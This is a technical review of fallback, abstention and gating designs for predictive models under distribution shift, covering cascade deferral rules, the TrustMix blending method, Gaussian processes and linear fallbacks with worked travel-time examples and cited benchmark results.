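# Fallback and abstention models under distribution shift: designs and trade-offs

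## What a fallback is and when switching to it helps

A predictive model learns from past examples how inputs relate to outcomes, then uses that relation to make predictions for new inputs. Developers usually measure its accuracy on examples from the same source as the training data, so the measured accuracy holds only while new inputs resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the inputs and outcomes encountered in use. Under distribution shift, errors tend to become more frequent, often while the model's reported confidence stays high. One remedy is to keep the model for ordinary inputs and use a substitute, called a fallback, for unusual ones. The fallback can be a fixed default prediction, a simpler model, a set of physical equations, a model with broader training data, or a range computed from recent errors. It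 can also be abstention, which means the system gives no prediction. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) traces the idea of abstention to the 1970s.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early discussion of the wider question, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered a model that meets a new distribution in use, with few or no labelled examples from it. They wanted the model to often perform well there, and the system to detect when it performs badly. Most of the methods they reviewed serve detection, but they also asked what a system should do after detecting an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one from a distribution other than the training distribution. One natural answer was to ask a person, though it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time. The system could also follow a conservative policy, a cautious course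 of action for uncertain situations. As far as they knew, nobody had yet combined such policies with the detection of OOD failures.

### Main model, gate and fallback

*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* describes a neural network that Google Maps runs in production to predict travel times. The 2021 paper reports over 40% fewer bad arrival estimates than the previous system in cities such as Sydney. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard, invented here for illustration, to a similar predictor. The learned predictor is the main model and supplies the estimate for most trips. For a road with very few recorded trips at that hour, the estimate is instead the distance divided by the speed limit. This crude formula is the fallback. The gate is the rule that chooses between them for each trip, such as "use the formula if fewer than 50 past trips match". The trips that the gate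 sends to the formula are the flagged inputs.

The gate and the fallback are separate design choices. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), whose *TrustMix* method blends a model's prediction with a stated default, point out that even a perfect OOD signal does not determine what to predict. The signal is a single number for how unusual the trip is, which is not enough to determine an arrival time.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

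Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between input and outcome, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, the share of night trips may double during a festival, while driving a given road at a given hour takes as long as before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

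The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. If the city cuts a road's speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, the same trip at the same hour takes longer, so p(y|x) has changed. Hodge and colleagues call this concept shift. They distinguish it from label shift, in which the mix of outcomes changes but the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. A gate that examines only the inputs cannot flag the slower trip, because the inputs look the same as before. It would need recent outcomes or some other record of the new limit.

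Many methods assume covariate shift because it lets them reuse the learned relation between inputs and outcomes. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable, since checking it requires outcomes that are missing at prediction time. They consider its untestability worse for safety because it allows the system to fail silently.

Thinly covered inputs come from a region with few training examples, whether or not the distribution has shifted. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for European cars. A rare European sign with only a few training images is thinly covered even though it is within the detector's intended domain, while a Chinese sign is outside that domain. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses "novelty rejection" for refusing an input because there is little training data near it, and "ambiguity rejection" for refusing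 one whose correct label is itself unclear. More training data would help with the rare sign but would do little for an input whose outcome is close to random.

Inputs that combine familiar parts in a new way are harder to detect. Gao (2026), in *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, studied models that predict how a cell's gene activity responds when an experimenter alters two genes together. The training data contained each gene altered alone, but never the pair. For one such model, GEARS, the Mahalanobis distance (a standard measure of how far a point lies from a cloud of data) did no better than chance at picking out the worst predictions. Neither gene was unusual on its own, so there was little novelty for the distance to measure.

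"Coverage" has two meanings in this literature, which can be distinguished as answer rate and interval coverage. In work on abstention, it is the share of inputs on which the system gives a prediction. A designer can fix that share and minimise the error on the answered inputs, or fix the error and maximise the share. In work on prediction ranges, coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the predicted range. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for building such ranges, guarantees coverage in this second sense. An arrival predictor with 90% coverage in the abstention sense gives no estimate for one trip in ten. With 90% coverage in the other sense, it can give every trip a range, but one trip in ten ends outside it.

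### The best switching rule

Suppose the main model and the fallback are both fixed and only the gate remains to be designed. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, solved this problem for cascades, chains of classifiers in which a cheap model goes first and an expensive one handles the inputs passed on to it. The quantity to minimise has three parts: the probability that the first model answers and is wrong, the probability that the second answers and is wrong, and a charge c for each input passed on. The gate can treat every input separately, so the total is smallest when the gate picks the cheaper option at each x. Keeping the main model costs its expected loss at x. Switching costs the fallback's expected loss at x, plus c. The best rule follows directly:

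**Use the fallback at x if its expected loss at x + c < the main model's expected loss at x.**

When every error counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, this becomes the rule that Jitkrittum and colleagues prove, which is to switch if the second model's probability of being correct exceeds the first model's by more than c. A wrong decision raises the expected loss at that input by the difference between the two sides of this inequality. A gate that errs only where the two sides are nearly equal therefore adds almost no loss.

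In a cascade, c represents computing time. Under mild conditions it can also represent a cap on the flagged share, because for each cap some value of c gives the same gate. In other systems, switching itself may do harm. *PROOF* (2026), a fallback system for a walking robot with a camera, notes that an all-or-nothing gate may switch back and forth rapidly and disturb the robot's movements. A penalty per flagged input does not capture this harm, which depends on how often consecutive decisions differ. *PROOF* kept such a gate only after testing its false alarms and misses on camera faults, including kinds absent from training.

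### Why the main model's confidence is not enough

The most common gate compares the main model's confidence, usually the highest probability it assigns to any class, with a threshold. This ignores half of the rule, the fallback's chance of being correct. Suppose the main model has a 60% chance of being correct on one image and an 80% chance on another, while the fallback has a 55% chance on the first and a 95% chance on the second. A gate with a 70% threshold switches to the fallback on the first image, which lowers the chance of a correct answer by 5 points, and keeps the main model on the second, where switching would raise that chance by 15 points.

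According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, confidence is enough to decide when to switch if ranking inputs by the main model's probability of being correct gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. This holds, for example, when the second model is equally likely to be correct on every input. Abstention also fits this case because the penalty for refusing to answer is the same for every input. The confidence threshold is then Chow's rule, which is optimal if the confidence equals the true probability of being correct.

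They name three settings in which confidence-based switching falls short. In one, the second model is a specialist. They paired a small general image classifier with a larger network trained on all the dog images in ImageNet, a standard photo collection, but only 2% or 4% of the other images. The confidence gate passed difficult non-dog images to the dog specialist. A gate that also used the specialist's confidence was clearly more accurate, but its advantage nearly disappeared when the second model was trained on all the images.

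Noisy labels waste switches in a different way. When the researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes, both models did badly on those classes. Low confidence still triggered a switch, so the gate used its budget on inputs where the second model was no better than the first.

The remaining setting is distribution shift. The training data had 500 images for each common class and 50 for each rare one, while the test set had equal numbers of every class. The larger model did better on rare classes, and a gate trained to predict when the main model would be wrong and the second model right made use of this difference. The experiment changes the mix of classes but adds no new kinds of input, and Jitkrittum and colleagues leave OOD inputs to future work.

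Confidence can also stop tracking the main model's errors. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, added artificial noise to small photographs in ten classes. At the mildest noise level, the large model was correct on 84% of images and the small one on 67%, so switching could have improved accuracy substantially. But a score for how well confidence selects the images to pass on, where 1 is ideal and 0 is random, fell from 0.686 on clean images to 0.35 under noise. Better switching could have recovered about 19 percentage points of accuracy. On a task with 100 classes, severe noise made both models fail, which no gate can fix. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also finds that confidence is an unreliable switching signal under shift for models of satellite images.

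Jitkrittum and colleagues addressed this with a learned gate, which improved results in all three settings. Their gate is a small network that takes the main model's output probabilities and learns from held-out examples when the second model would do better. But when the dog specialist had also been trained on 8% of the non-dog images, its errors became harder to predict, and the gate fitted its training set but did not generalize to new images. In a test on eye images for glaucoma, *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that two learned methods got worse once they passed on about 15% and 40% of the images respectively, while simpler gates based on the model's uncertainty kept improving. The test images were in-distribution, so the result is evidence against learned gates even without distribution shift.

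### How much a fallback gains

On the inputs that the gate keeps, adding a fallback changes nothing. All of the gain therefore comes from the flagged ones:

**Gain = flagged share × (main model's error on flagged inputs − fallback's error on flagged inputs).**

If each switch carries a charge c, the flagged share times c comes off this figure.

In this example, the gate flags 10% of inputs. The main model is wrong on 5% of the kept inputs and would be wrong on 40% of the flagged ones, while the fallback is wrong on 25% of the flagged ones. Using the main model for everything gives a total error of 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 40% = 8.5%. Using the fallback for the flagged inputs lowers it by 1.5 percentage points, to 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 25% = 7.0%. A 25% error rate would be poor on ordinary inputs, but the fallback helps here because the main model would be wrong more often on the flagged ones.

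If half of the flags are now false alarms, the correct flags make up 5% of all inputs and lower total error by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points. The false alarms are ordinary inputs, on which the main model is wrong 5% of the time and the cruder fallback 15%, so they raise total error by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. Total error therefore falls by 0.25 points, from 6.75% to 6.5%. (The starting error is lower than before because there are fewer hard inputs.) With these error rates, the gain disappears when 60% of flags are false alarms, and beyond that point the whole system does worse than the main model alone. The system also misses a possible 0.15-point reduction in total error for every 1% of inputs that are hard but not flagged.

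The formula's two error rates are hard to estimate because both refer to flagged inputs, few of which have labelled outcomes. A developer who estimates them from ordinary held-out data will tend to underestimate the main model's error rate and may reject a useful fallback.

Gao's gene experiments show whether switching helps in practice. The fallback predicts the effect of a gene pair by adding the two measured single-gene effects. One gate flags a pair when the main model's prediction is far from this sum, and another flags it when the prediction is large. The table gives mean absolute errors on two data sets, named after the researchers who collected them. Ridge is a linear regression; CPA and GEARS are neural networks. "Best possible" means choosing the more accurate of the two predictions for every pair, which requires knowing the outcome.

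| Main model and data | Always main model | With gate | Always fallback | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, Norman | 0.0118 | 0.0122 | 0.0142 | 0.0115 |
| CPA, Norman | 0.0175 | 0.0143 | 0.0142 | 0.0135 |
| GEARS, Norman | 0.0336 | 0.0144 | 0.0142 | 0.0142 |
| CPA, Joung–Zhang | 0.0192 | 0.0186 | 0.0190 | 0.0177 |

The first three rows use the distance from the sum as the gate, and the last uses the size of the prediction. The gate cuts GEARS's error by more than half, but always using the fallback is slightly better, so it makes sense to drop GEARS. A comparison with GEARS alone would have hidden this. Ridge beats the fallback in 60 of 75 evaluations, and switching makes it worse. Ridge's errors do tend to grow with its distance from the sum, so the gate ranks them tolerably well, but it still picks inputs on which the fallback is no better. Switching beats both the main model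 alone and the fallback alone only in the last row, where it achieves less than a third of the available improvement over the fallback. This small advantage is less certain because the row shows the best result among four gates on only 44 gene pairs.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) also found that switching can lower accuracy. It passed one model's least confident judgements to another model, and for one type of hallucination, accuracy fell at every switching rate tested.

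Safety engineers measure these effects separately. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) measure a monitor's safety benefit, the hazard that remains after its use, and its availability cost (the harm it does to the system's performance). In a study of camera-based aircraft landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that all its monitors together correctly rejected about 50% of error sources at an availability cost of about 0.3. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse an undetected error is than a needless refusal. The gain formula above weights all errors equally, but the switching rule can account for this difference through the choice of loss.

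### What it means to trust a fallback

A fallback may be called "trusted" because it is accurate, because its errors are predictable, or because a guarantee backs it. The gain formula uses the first sense and measures accuracy relative to the main model. Switching helps when the fallback's expected loss on the flagged inputs is lower than the main model's by more than the loss that switching adds.

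A fallback with predictable errors may be useful even if it is less accurate on average than the main model. For example, dividing distance by the speed limit almost always underestimates travel time in heavy traffic, but a driver who knows this can add a margin. On an unfamiliar road, the main model may overestimate or underestimate the time by an unknown amount, so the driver can't correct for its error.

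A guarantee is a proven statement about how often the output fails under stated conditions. For example, a conformal range might be guaranteed to contain the true arrival time in at least 90% of cases if new trips are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the trips carries no information. Distribution shift can break that condition, and no method can guarantee accuracy under arbitrary shift. A guaranteed range may also be too wide to be useful. A range of zero to ten hours would meet the 90% requirement for most city trips. The gain formula doesn't measure predictability or guarantees, so a fallback chosen for either may not reduce average error but can still suit users who have to plan around mistakes.

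## Reverting to a stated default prediction

The simplest fallback that still gives an answer is a default prediction that is the same for every input. For the travel-time predictor, it could be the average duration of all past trips, with a wide range around it. TrustMix, Ziomek and colleagues' blending method, gives such a default more weight as inputs become less like the training data. The user chooses the default, and the trained model stays unchanged.

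### What networks do without a stated default

Every neural network produces some output far from its training data, even if its developer hasn't planned for it. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied fully connected networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. They proved that, for infinitely wide networks of this kind, some training sets make the average output grow without limit as the input moves away from the data. In their small experiments, the networks typically continued the trend at the edge of the training data. Adding one layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer to a standard mean and spread, was enough to bound the output. The bound prevents absurdly large values, but the developer still does not choose where the output settles.

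Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more convenient pattern in networks that take images or text. Across eight datasets, as inputs became more unusual, predictions moved closer to the best constant prediction (the one that minimises the training loss without using the input). They traced this to weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's constant terms determine the output.

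A developer can use this drift by choosing a loss for which the best constant output is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a ten-class image model to predict a reward of +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining, so a model that drifts to its best constant output abstains. But the drift did not occur on adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the model, and Kang and colleagues could not yet say when developers can rely on it. TrustMix imposes the reversion rather than relying on the drift.

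### The blend, the distance and the gate

TrustMix averages two predicted distributions:

**p(y|x) = T(x) · p_f(y|x) + (1 − T(x)) · p₀(y|x)**

Here p_f is the main model's distribution and p₀ is the fallback's. The gate returns a trust weight T(x) between 0 and 1 instead of choosing one of the two.

The weight depends on how far the input lies from the training data. TrustMix measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, applied to the network's features, the numbers that its inner layers compute from an input. If z is the input's feature vector, m the average feature vector of the training data and S their covariance matrix, then the distance (in squared form) is

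**D(x) = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m).**

S⁻¹ adjusts each deviation for the training data's spread and correlations. Suppose the features are trip length and number of junctions, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A long trip with many junctions, at (2, 2), has D = 4.2, while one with very few junctions, at (2, −2), has D = 80, although both points are the same straight-line distance from the average. For deep networks, TrustMix averages the distances from several layers, which Ziomek and colleagues found more informative than the last layer alone.

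The gate converts D into trust through T = 1/(1 + e^g(D)), where g is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 16 units. All its weights are positive and its activation functions never decrease, so a larger D can never produce a smaller g. A small constant keeps every weight above zero, so g grows without limit as D increases and T approaches zero. The proof holds for any fitted parameter values, but it does not determine how quickly trust falls. It also offers no protection against unfamiliar inputs whose features look ordinary, such as Gao's gene pairs, because their D is small. The gate could use other signals, such as the score of a one-class detector (a model that learns only what ordinary inputs look like).

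Unless the user supplies a better one, the fallback for regression is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the main model's predictions on the training data. This assumes that outcomes far from the training data have the same average and spread as those predictions. The spread is likely to be somewhat too small, because predictions vary less than outcomes. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 minutes and a well-fitted model explains 64% of their variance, its predictions have a standard deviation of 8 minutes.

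### A worked example

The blend has the following mean and variance, where f and σ_f are the main model's mean and standard deviation, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the fallback's:

**Mean = T·f + (1 − T)·μ₀**

**Variance = T·σ_f² + (1 − T)·σ₀² + T(1 − T)(f − μ₀)²**

Suppose the main model predicts 40 minutes with a standard deviation of 4, the default is 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, and the gate gives the main model a weight of T = 0.25. The combined prediction has a mean of 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25 minutes. Its variance is 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 × 20² = 4 + 75 + 75 = 154, so its standard deviation is 12.4 minutes.

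| Trust weight T | Mean (minutes) | Standard deviation (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 7.8 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 12.4 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 |

The last term of the variance measures how much the two predictions disagree. Because of this term, reducing trust by a tenth nearly doubles the stated uncertainty, and the blend at T = 0.25 is less certain than either prediction alone. The exact blend at this trust level has two peaks, near 20 and 40 minutes. For convenience, TrustMix replaces it with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance, which peaks at 25 minutes.

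### Fitting the gate without OOD data

Ziomek and colleagues fit the gate by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on validation data not used to train the main model. The NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that a prediction assigned to the actual outcome. A lower NLL is better, and confident errors increase it sharply. The same fit adjusts the main model's stated spread, or its class scores in classification.

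None of this requires OOD examples, because some validation inputs are more unusual than others. If the main model is overconfident on the more distant ones, trusting it less there lowers the NLL, and the monotone gate extends this pattern to greater distances. To test this explanation, the researchers removed validation points either at random or starting with the most distant. Removing the distant points typically harmed OOD performance much more, both on ImageNet and on a task of predicting a cargo ship's engine power. A developer who cleans outliers from the validation set would therefore discard the examples that the gate learns from.

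Other evidence favours using some OOD data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared ways of correcting a classifier's confidence on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new medical scanners and new locations. For single models, the corrections worked best under shift when fitted on ordinary validation data plus about a tenth as many unrelated photographs of textures. Adding these photographs often worsened calibration on in-distribution images, and it often did harm when several models were averaged. A correction based on distance from the training data had mixed effects. The study did not include TrustMix, but it suggests that fitting a gate only on ordinary data may miss an improvement that requires little extra data.

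### Results on regression

The synthetic test uses random functions of ten variables. The main model trains on 1,000 points with every coordinate between −1 and 1. The test points have coordinates between −2 and 2, so only about one in a thousand falls inside the training region. In a second, non-stationary version, the functions vary less at points far from the centre, so a default based on the training region overstates their spread there.

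Ziomek and colleagues also trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces and tested it on artificially corrupted images. The closest competing method uses the same distance D, but keeps the main model's mean and multiplies its standard deviation by A + B·D(x), with A and B fitted on validation data. The table gives the median negative log-likelihood (NLL) over ten runs.

| Method | Synthetic | Non-stationary | Corrupted faces |
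|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 18.99 | 11.29 | 8.36 |
| Distance-aware scaling | 2.18 | 1.72 | 2.12 |
| TrustMix, default fallback | 1.44 | 0.71 | 1.57 |
| TrustMix, true prior as fallback | 1.41 | 0.66 | n/a |
| True prior alone (calculated) | 1.42 | 0.66 | n/a |

The last row, calculated from the definition of the synthetic task, gives the expected score for ignoring the main model and always predicting the distribution from which the functions were drawn. TrustMix with that distribution as its fallback improves on this score by at most 0.01. Exact inference from the training data, with full knowledge of how the functions were generated, reaches only 1.39 and 0.64. The drop from 18.99 to 1.44 therefore shows that TrustMix can abandon a failing model, but the task hardly tests whether it can keep a model where it is still useful.

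The face results are more informative because TrustMix also slightly improves the NLL on clean images, from 0.39 to 0.34. On corrupted images, the main model's 95% ranges contain the true age only 60% of the time. If this network drifted towards a default, as Kang and colleagues observed on the same collection of faces, the drift was too weak to make its ranges wide enough. TrustMix raises coverage to 83%, and its ranges have an average width of 2.70, compared with 2.04 for the main model. Distance-aware scaling reaches 85%, but its ranges have an average width of 18.64. It can only widen the range around a prediction that may be badly wrong. TrustMix also moves the centre of the range, and the fallback's spread limits its width.

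Gains are smaller elsewhere. On weather data from new places and seasons, TrustMix lowers the NLL from 1.64 to 0.24, but a method that averages several randomly thinned copies of the network and rescales their spread reaches 0.26. For a model trained to predict review scores on Amazon and tested on Google Play, TrustMix and distance-aware scaling tie at 1.40. On two tasks, TrustMix's 95% ranges contain slightly fewer outcomes than the main model's, with 85% against 89% on shifted weather data and 91% against 93% on ship power. The narrow default spread may contribute, though Ziomek and colleagues note that they fitted every method for NLL, not coverage.

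How much TrustMix can gain also depends on how well distance tracks error. A rank correlation of 1 means two quantities have identical order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation between D and the main model's NLL is 0.49 for faces, 0.22 for weather, 0.09 for Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, and 0.08 for ship power. All four are statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.08 gives the gate little information about error.

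### Results on classification

In classification, TrustMix blends a network's raw class scores with a default before the network converts them into probabilities. The default is each class's average score over the training data. TrustMix shrinks uncertain scores, so a flagged image gets a flatter set of probabilities.

The next table shows results on images with the most severe level of artificial corruption. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides all class scores by one fitted constant. Each cell gives ECE, then NLL, averaged over three runs.

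| Method | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.288 / 3.61 | 0.028 / 3.25 | 0.040 / 3.49 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.225 / 3.36 | 0.101 / 3.27 | 0.183 / 3.61 |
| TrustMix | 0.192 / 3.45 | 0.021 / 3.28 | 0.069 / 3.67 |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, TrustMix has the lowest calibration error, but its lead over temperature scaling is within the statistical error. On ImageNet, its lead is large. In Ziomek and colleagues' ResNet-152 results, the untouched model does better than TrustMix on both measures, which contradicts their statement that TrustMix has the lowest or joint-lowest OOD calibration error in every setting. On uncorrupted images, though, TrustMix lowers the same model's calibration error from 0.132 to 0.017. This resembles the trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues found between calibration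 on ordinary and shifted images.

### Soft mixing and hard switching

On the corrupted ImageNet images, the fallback did not have a lower NLL than the main model in any of the five groups, even the most distant, so the switching rule gives no reason to use it in a hard gate. Blending the two models still gave a lower NLL than either model alone.

Mixing a model's prediction with a default can score better than using either alone. Suppose a model for a two-class task always states 95% confidence but is correct only 80% of the time. Its average NLL is −0.8 ln 0.95 − 0.2 ln 0.05 = 0.64. A default of 50% for each class scores ln 2 = 0.69, which is worse. Giving the model two thirds of the weight and the default one third lowers the stated confidence to 80% and the NLL to 0.50. The default contributes no information about the class, but mixing it in corrects the model's overconfidence. A hard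 gate cannot do this because it must use one of the two predictions unchanged.

The ImageNet comparison used the main model after TrustMix had adjusted its scores on ordinary images. The table shows no gain in NLL over the untouched models.

Soft mixing also limits the damage when the gate makes a wrong decision. The exact blend gives every outcome at least 1 − T times the fallback's probability, so its NLL can exceed the fallback's by at most −ln(1 − T), which is 0.29 when T = 0.25. This bound does not hold for TrustMix's normal approximation or its blending of class scores. Changing the weight gradually also avoids the sudden jumps that concerned the designers of the walking robot's fallback system. However, the worse prediction still influences the blend. In the travel-time example, the blend's mean is 25 minutes even if the main model's prediction of 40 is correct.

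Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, had already blended a classifier with a default that gives each of M classes the probability 1/M. Their trust weight is

**T(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ·p_out(x)),**

where p_in and p_out estimate how common an input is among task images and among images in general, and λ sets the prior odds of an OOD input. Both estimates are sums of bell-shaped curves. If every curve in p_out is wider than every curve in p_in, p_in vanishes faster far from the data and every class probability approaches 1/M. The theorem also gives a distance beyond which no class can exceed (1 + ε)/M for any chosen ε. TrustMix has no such explicit distance, but Meinke and Hein need OOD examples, for which they used a collection of 80 million small images. Because their default is uniform, the most probable class never changes.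 The same averaging can also combine two trained classifiers.

### Gaussian processes revert without a gate

A Gaussian process is a regression method whose default prediction is a prior stated by the user. The prior gives a mean and a spread for the outcome before any data arrive. The user also chooses a kernel, which determines how strongly outcomes at two inputs are correlated. With the common radial basis function kernel, the correlation falls towards zero as the inputs get further apart. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) treats a Gaussian process with this kernel as the classic example of a model whose uncertainty reflects distance from the training data.

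After a single noise-free observation y, a Gaussian process with prior mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ gives a prediction with mean μ₀ + ρ(y − μ₀) and variance σ₀²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the new outcome and the observed one. Suppose the prior mean is 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, the observed trip took 40 minutes and ρ = 0.25. The predicted mean is 25 minutes, as in the TrustMix example, but the standard deviation is 9.7 instead of 12.4. For a fixed kernel, the spread of a Gaussian process never exceeds that of its prior and does not depend on the observed values, whereas TrustMix widens its range when the main model and the default disagree.

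For Gaussian processes, the default prediction is the prior mean, which the Python library scikit-learn sets to zero or to the mean of the training data, according to its guide *Gaussian Processes*. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues, 2022) applies a related idea to networks that treat their weights as uncertain, making the prior over the weights depend on the input's distance from the training set. Developers can apply this method after training.

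Whether a Gaussian process reverts to its prior depends on its kernel. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne use the fact that the average prediction of an infinitely wide trained network equals the mean of a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. For ReLU networks without layer normalisation, that kernel grows with the size of the input instead of fading, so the process need not return to its prior and its mean can grow without limit.

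Standard Gaussian processes also require a lot of computation on large datasets. Ziomek and colleagues compared the methods on optimisation tasks, in which a model's predicted mean and spread determine where to test an unknown function next. A network with TrustMix closely matched a Gaussian process in average rank on seven benchmark functions of two variables, starting from 20 points. With ten variables and 5,000 starting points, it ranked above an approximation to the Gaussian process that requires less computation.

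### What a constant default gains and loses

A constant default makes the size of the error easier to anticipate. If flagged trips have mean duration μ* and variance v, a default of μ₀ has a mean squared error of v + (μ₀ − μ*)², however unusual the inputs are. With a default of 20 minutes, an actual mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, this is 100 + 25 = 125, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 11 minutes. A network that extrapolates a trend can make errors that grow without bound as inputs become more extreme. The default can still fail badly when the outcomes shift. If a bridge closure raises the mean duration of flagged trips to 40 minutes, the root-mean-square error rises to about 22 minutes even if the standard deviation stays at 10, and the default is usually too low.

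The default ignores all information in the input, so a 2 km trip and a 60 km trip get the same estimate. When the default equals the average outcome on flagged inputs, the main model has a lower squared error if it explains any of the variation in their outcomes. Replacing the main model with a constant therefore improves point predictions only after that model has deteriorated severely. Blending the two predictions can help earlier if the main model is overconfident.

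TrustMix's p₀ may vary with the input, as the true prior did in the non-stationary test, where the true prior's spread shrank with distance from the centre. For an unfamiliar road, p₀ could be centred on the distance divided by the speed limit. This would give the 2 km and 60 km trips different default predictions, but it assumes that the relation between distance and time still holds on that road.

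## Simple models under extrapolation

Unlike a constant default, a straight line fitted to past trips can give different estimates for a 2 km trip and a 60 km trip. Engineering guidance often recommends a simple model like this as the fallback. SE-ML's practice guide *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference* orders models "from most capable to most reliable" and places "a simpler, more constrained, or more interpretable alternative" behind the main model. The assumption behind this advice is that a low-capacity model, one that can represent only a few kinds of relation, is more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

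Many unfamiliar inputs require extrapolation. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) defines extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training examples. In one example, the training patients are between 25 and 60 years old, but the Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A prediction for a 50-year-old Hispanic patient is then an extrapolation, although 50 is an ordinary age in the data. With many variables, a large share of ordinary test inputs can lie outside the hull, so an input that requires extrapolation need not be OOD. A demanding test therefore withholds a whole region of the data from training.

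### A test on nine scientific datasets

Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, ran such a test on nine datasets. Six concern materials, with outcomes such as the melting temperature of compounds, the strength of concrete and the heat capacity of organic molecules. The other three concern the weight of fish, the noise of airfoils and the number of rings in abalone shells. The datasets range from 158 to 4,175 examples.

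To simulate extrapolation, the researchers grouped similar examples into between 3 and 10 clusters and assigned each whole cluster to the training, validation or test set. For comparison, they also split the data at random, with 80% for training. They made ten splits of each kind per dataset.

The simple model was a linear regression with a single input. An automated search built this input by raising the original variables to various powers or taking their logarithms, then multiplying two to five of the results together. After 500,000 attempts, it kept the product with the highest squared correlation with the outcome in the validation set. For concrete, one such product rises with cement content and age, and falls with water and fine aggregate content. The competing "black boxes" were a random forest of 100 trees and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Both used all the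 original variables and their software's default settings.

The error measure is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the test outcomes. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that always predicts the average test outcome scores 1.

| Split | Median error, linear | Median error, black boxes | Comparisons won by black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (interpolation) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87% |
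| Whole clusters (extrapolation) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 60% |

The linear models have twice the error of the black boxes in interpolation but only about 5% more in extrapolation. The gap narrows mainly because the black boxes' error more than doubles, while the linear models' error rises by about a fifth. But the black boxes are still more accurate in 60% of the extrapolation comparisons, so a developer who always switched to the linear model in a new region would lose accuracy more often than gain it. Neither type of model extrapolates well. The linear models' median error of 0.81 corresponds to explaining about 34% of the variance in outcomes, and the black boxes' 0.77 corresponds to about 41%.

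The results give more support to using the simple model as a fallback with predictable errors. A developer who relied on random splits would expect an error of 0.67 from the linear model and find 0.81 in a new region, but would expect 0.33 from the black boxes and find 0.77.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. For fish weight and heat capacity, the linear models almost always won in extrapolation. In both datasets, the constructed inputs had squared correlations above 0.85 with the outcome, and Muckley and colleagues suggest using this correlation as a rough guide to when a linear model will win. But they calculated it over the whole dataset, including the test clusters. A developer facing a new region doesn't have its outcomes and can only check the correlation in familiar regions.

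The design favours the linear models in the cluster splits, because the search for the best input used outcomes from the validation clusters, a region absent from the black boxes' training data. The search could therefore select a relation that held outside the training region. Giving the black boxes the same constructed input improved their extrapolation or left it unchanged in most cases. Some of the linear models' success may therefore come from a well-chosen input rather than from low capacity.

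### When dropping a nonlinear pattern helps

Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, give a mathematical condition under which a linear model beats a flexible one. They consider a training environment s and a new environment t, such as two cities. In each environment e, the average outcome at input x is

**m_e(x) = ℓ(x) + g_e(x).**

Here ℓ is a linear part that both environments share, such as a fixed number of minutes per kilometre. The nonlinear part, g_e, can differ between the environments. It might add time for particular combinations of road and hour, such as streets near schools at 8 a.m. By definition, g_e contains nothing that a linear function could capture.

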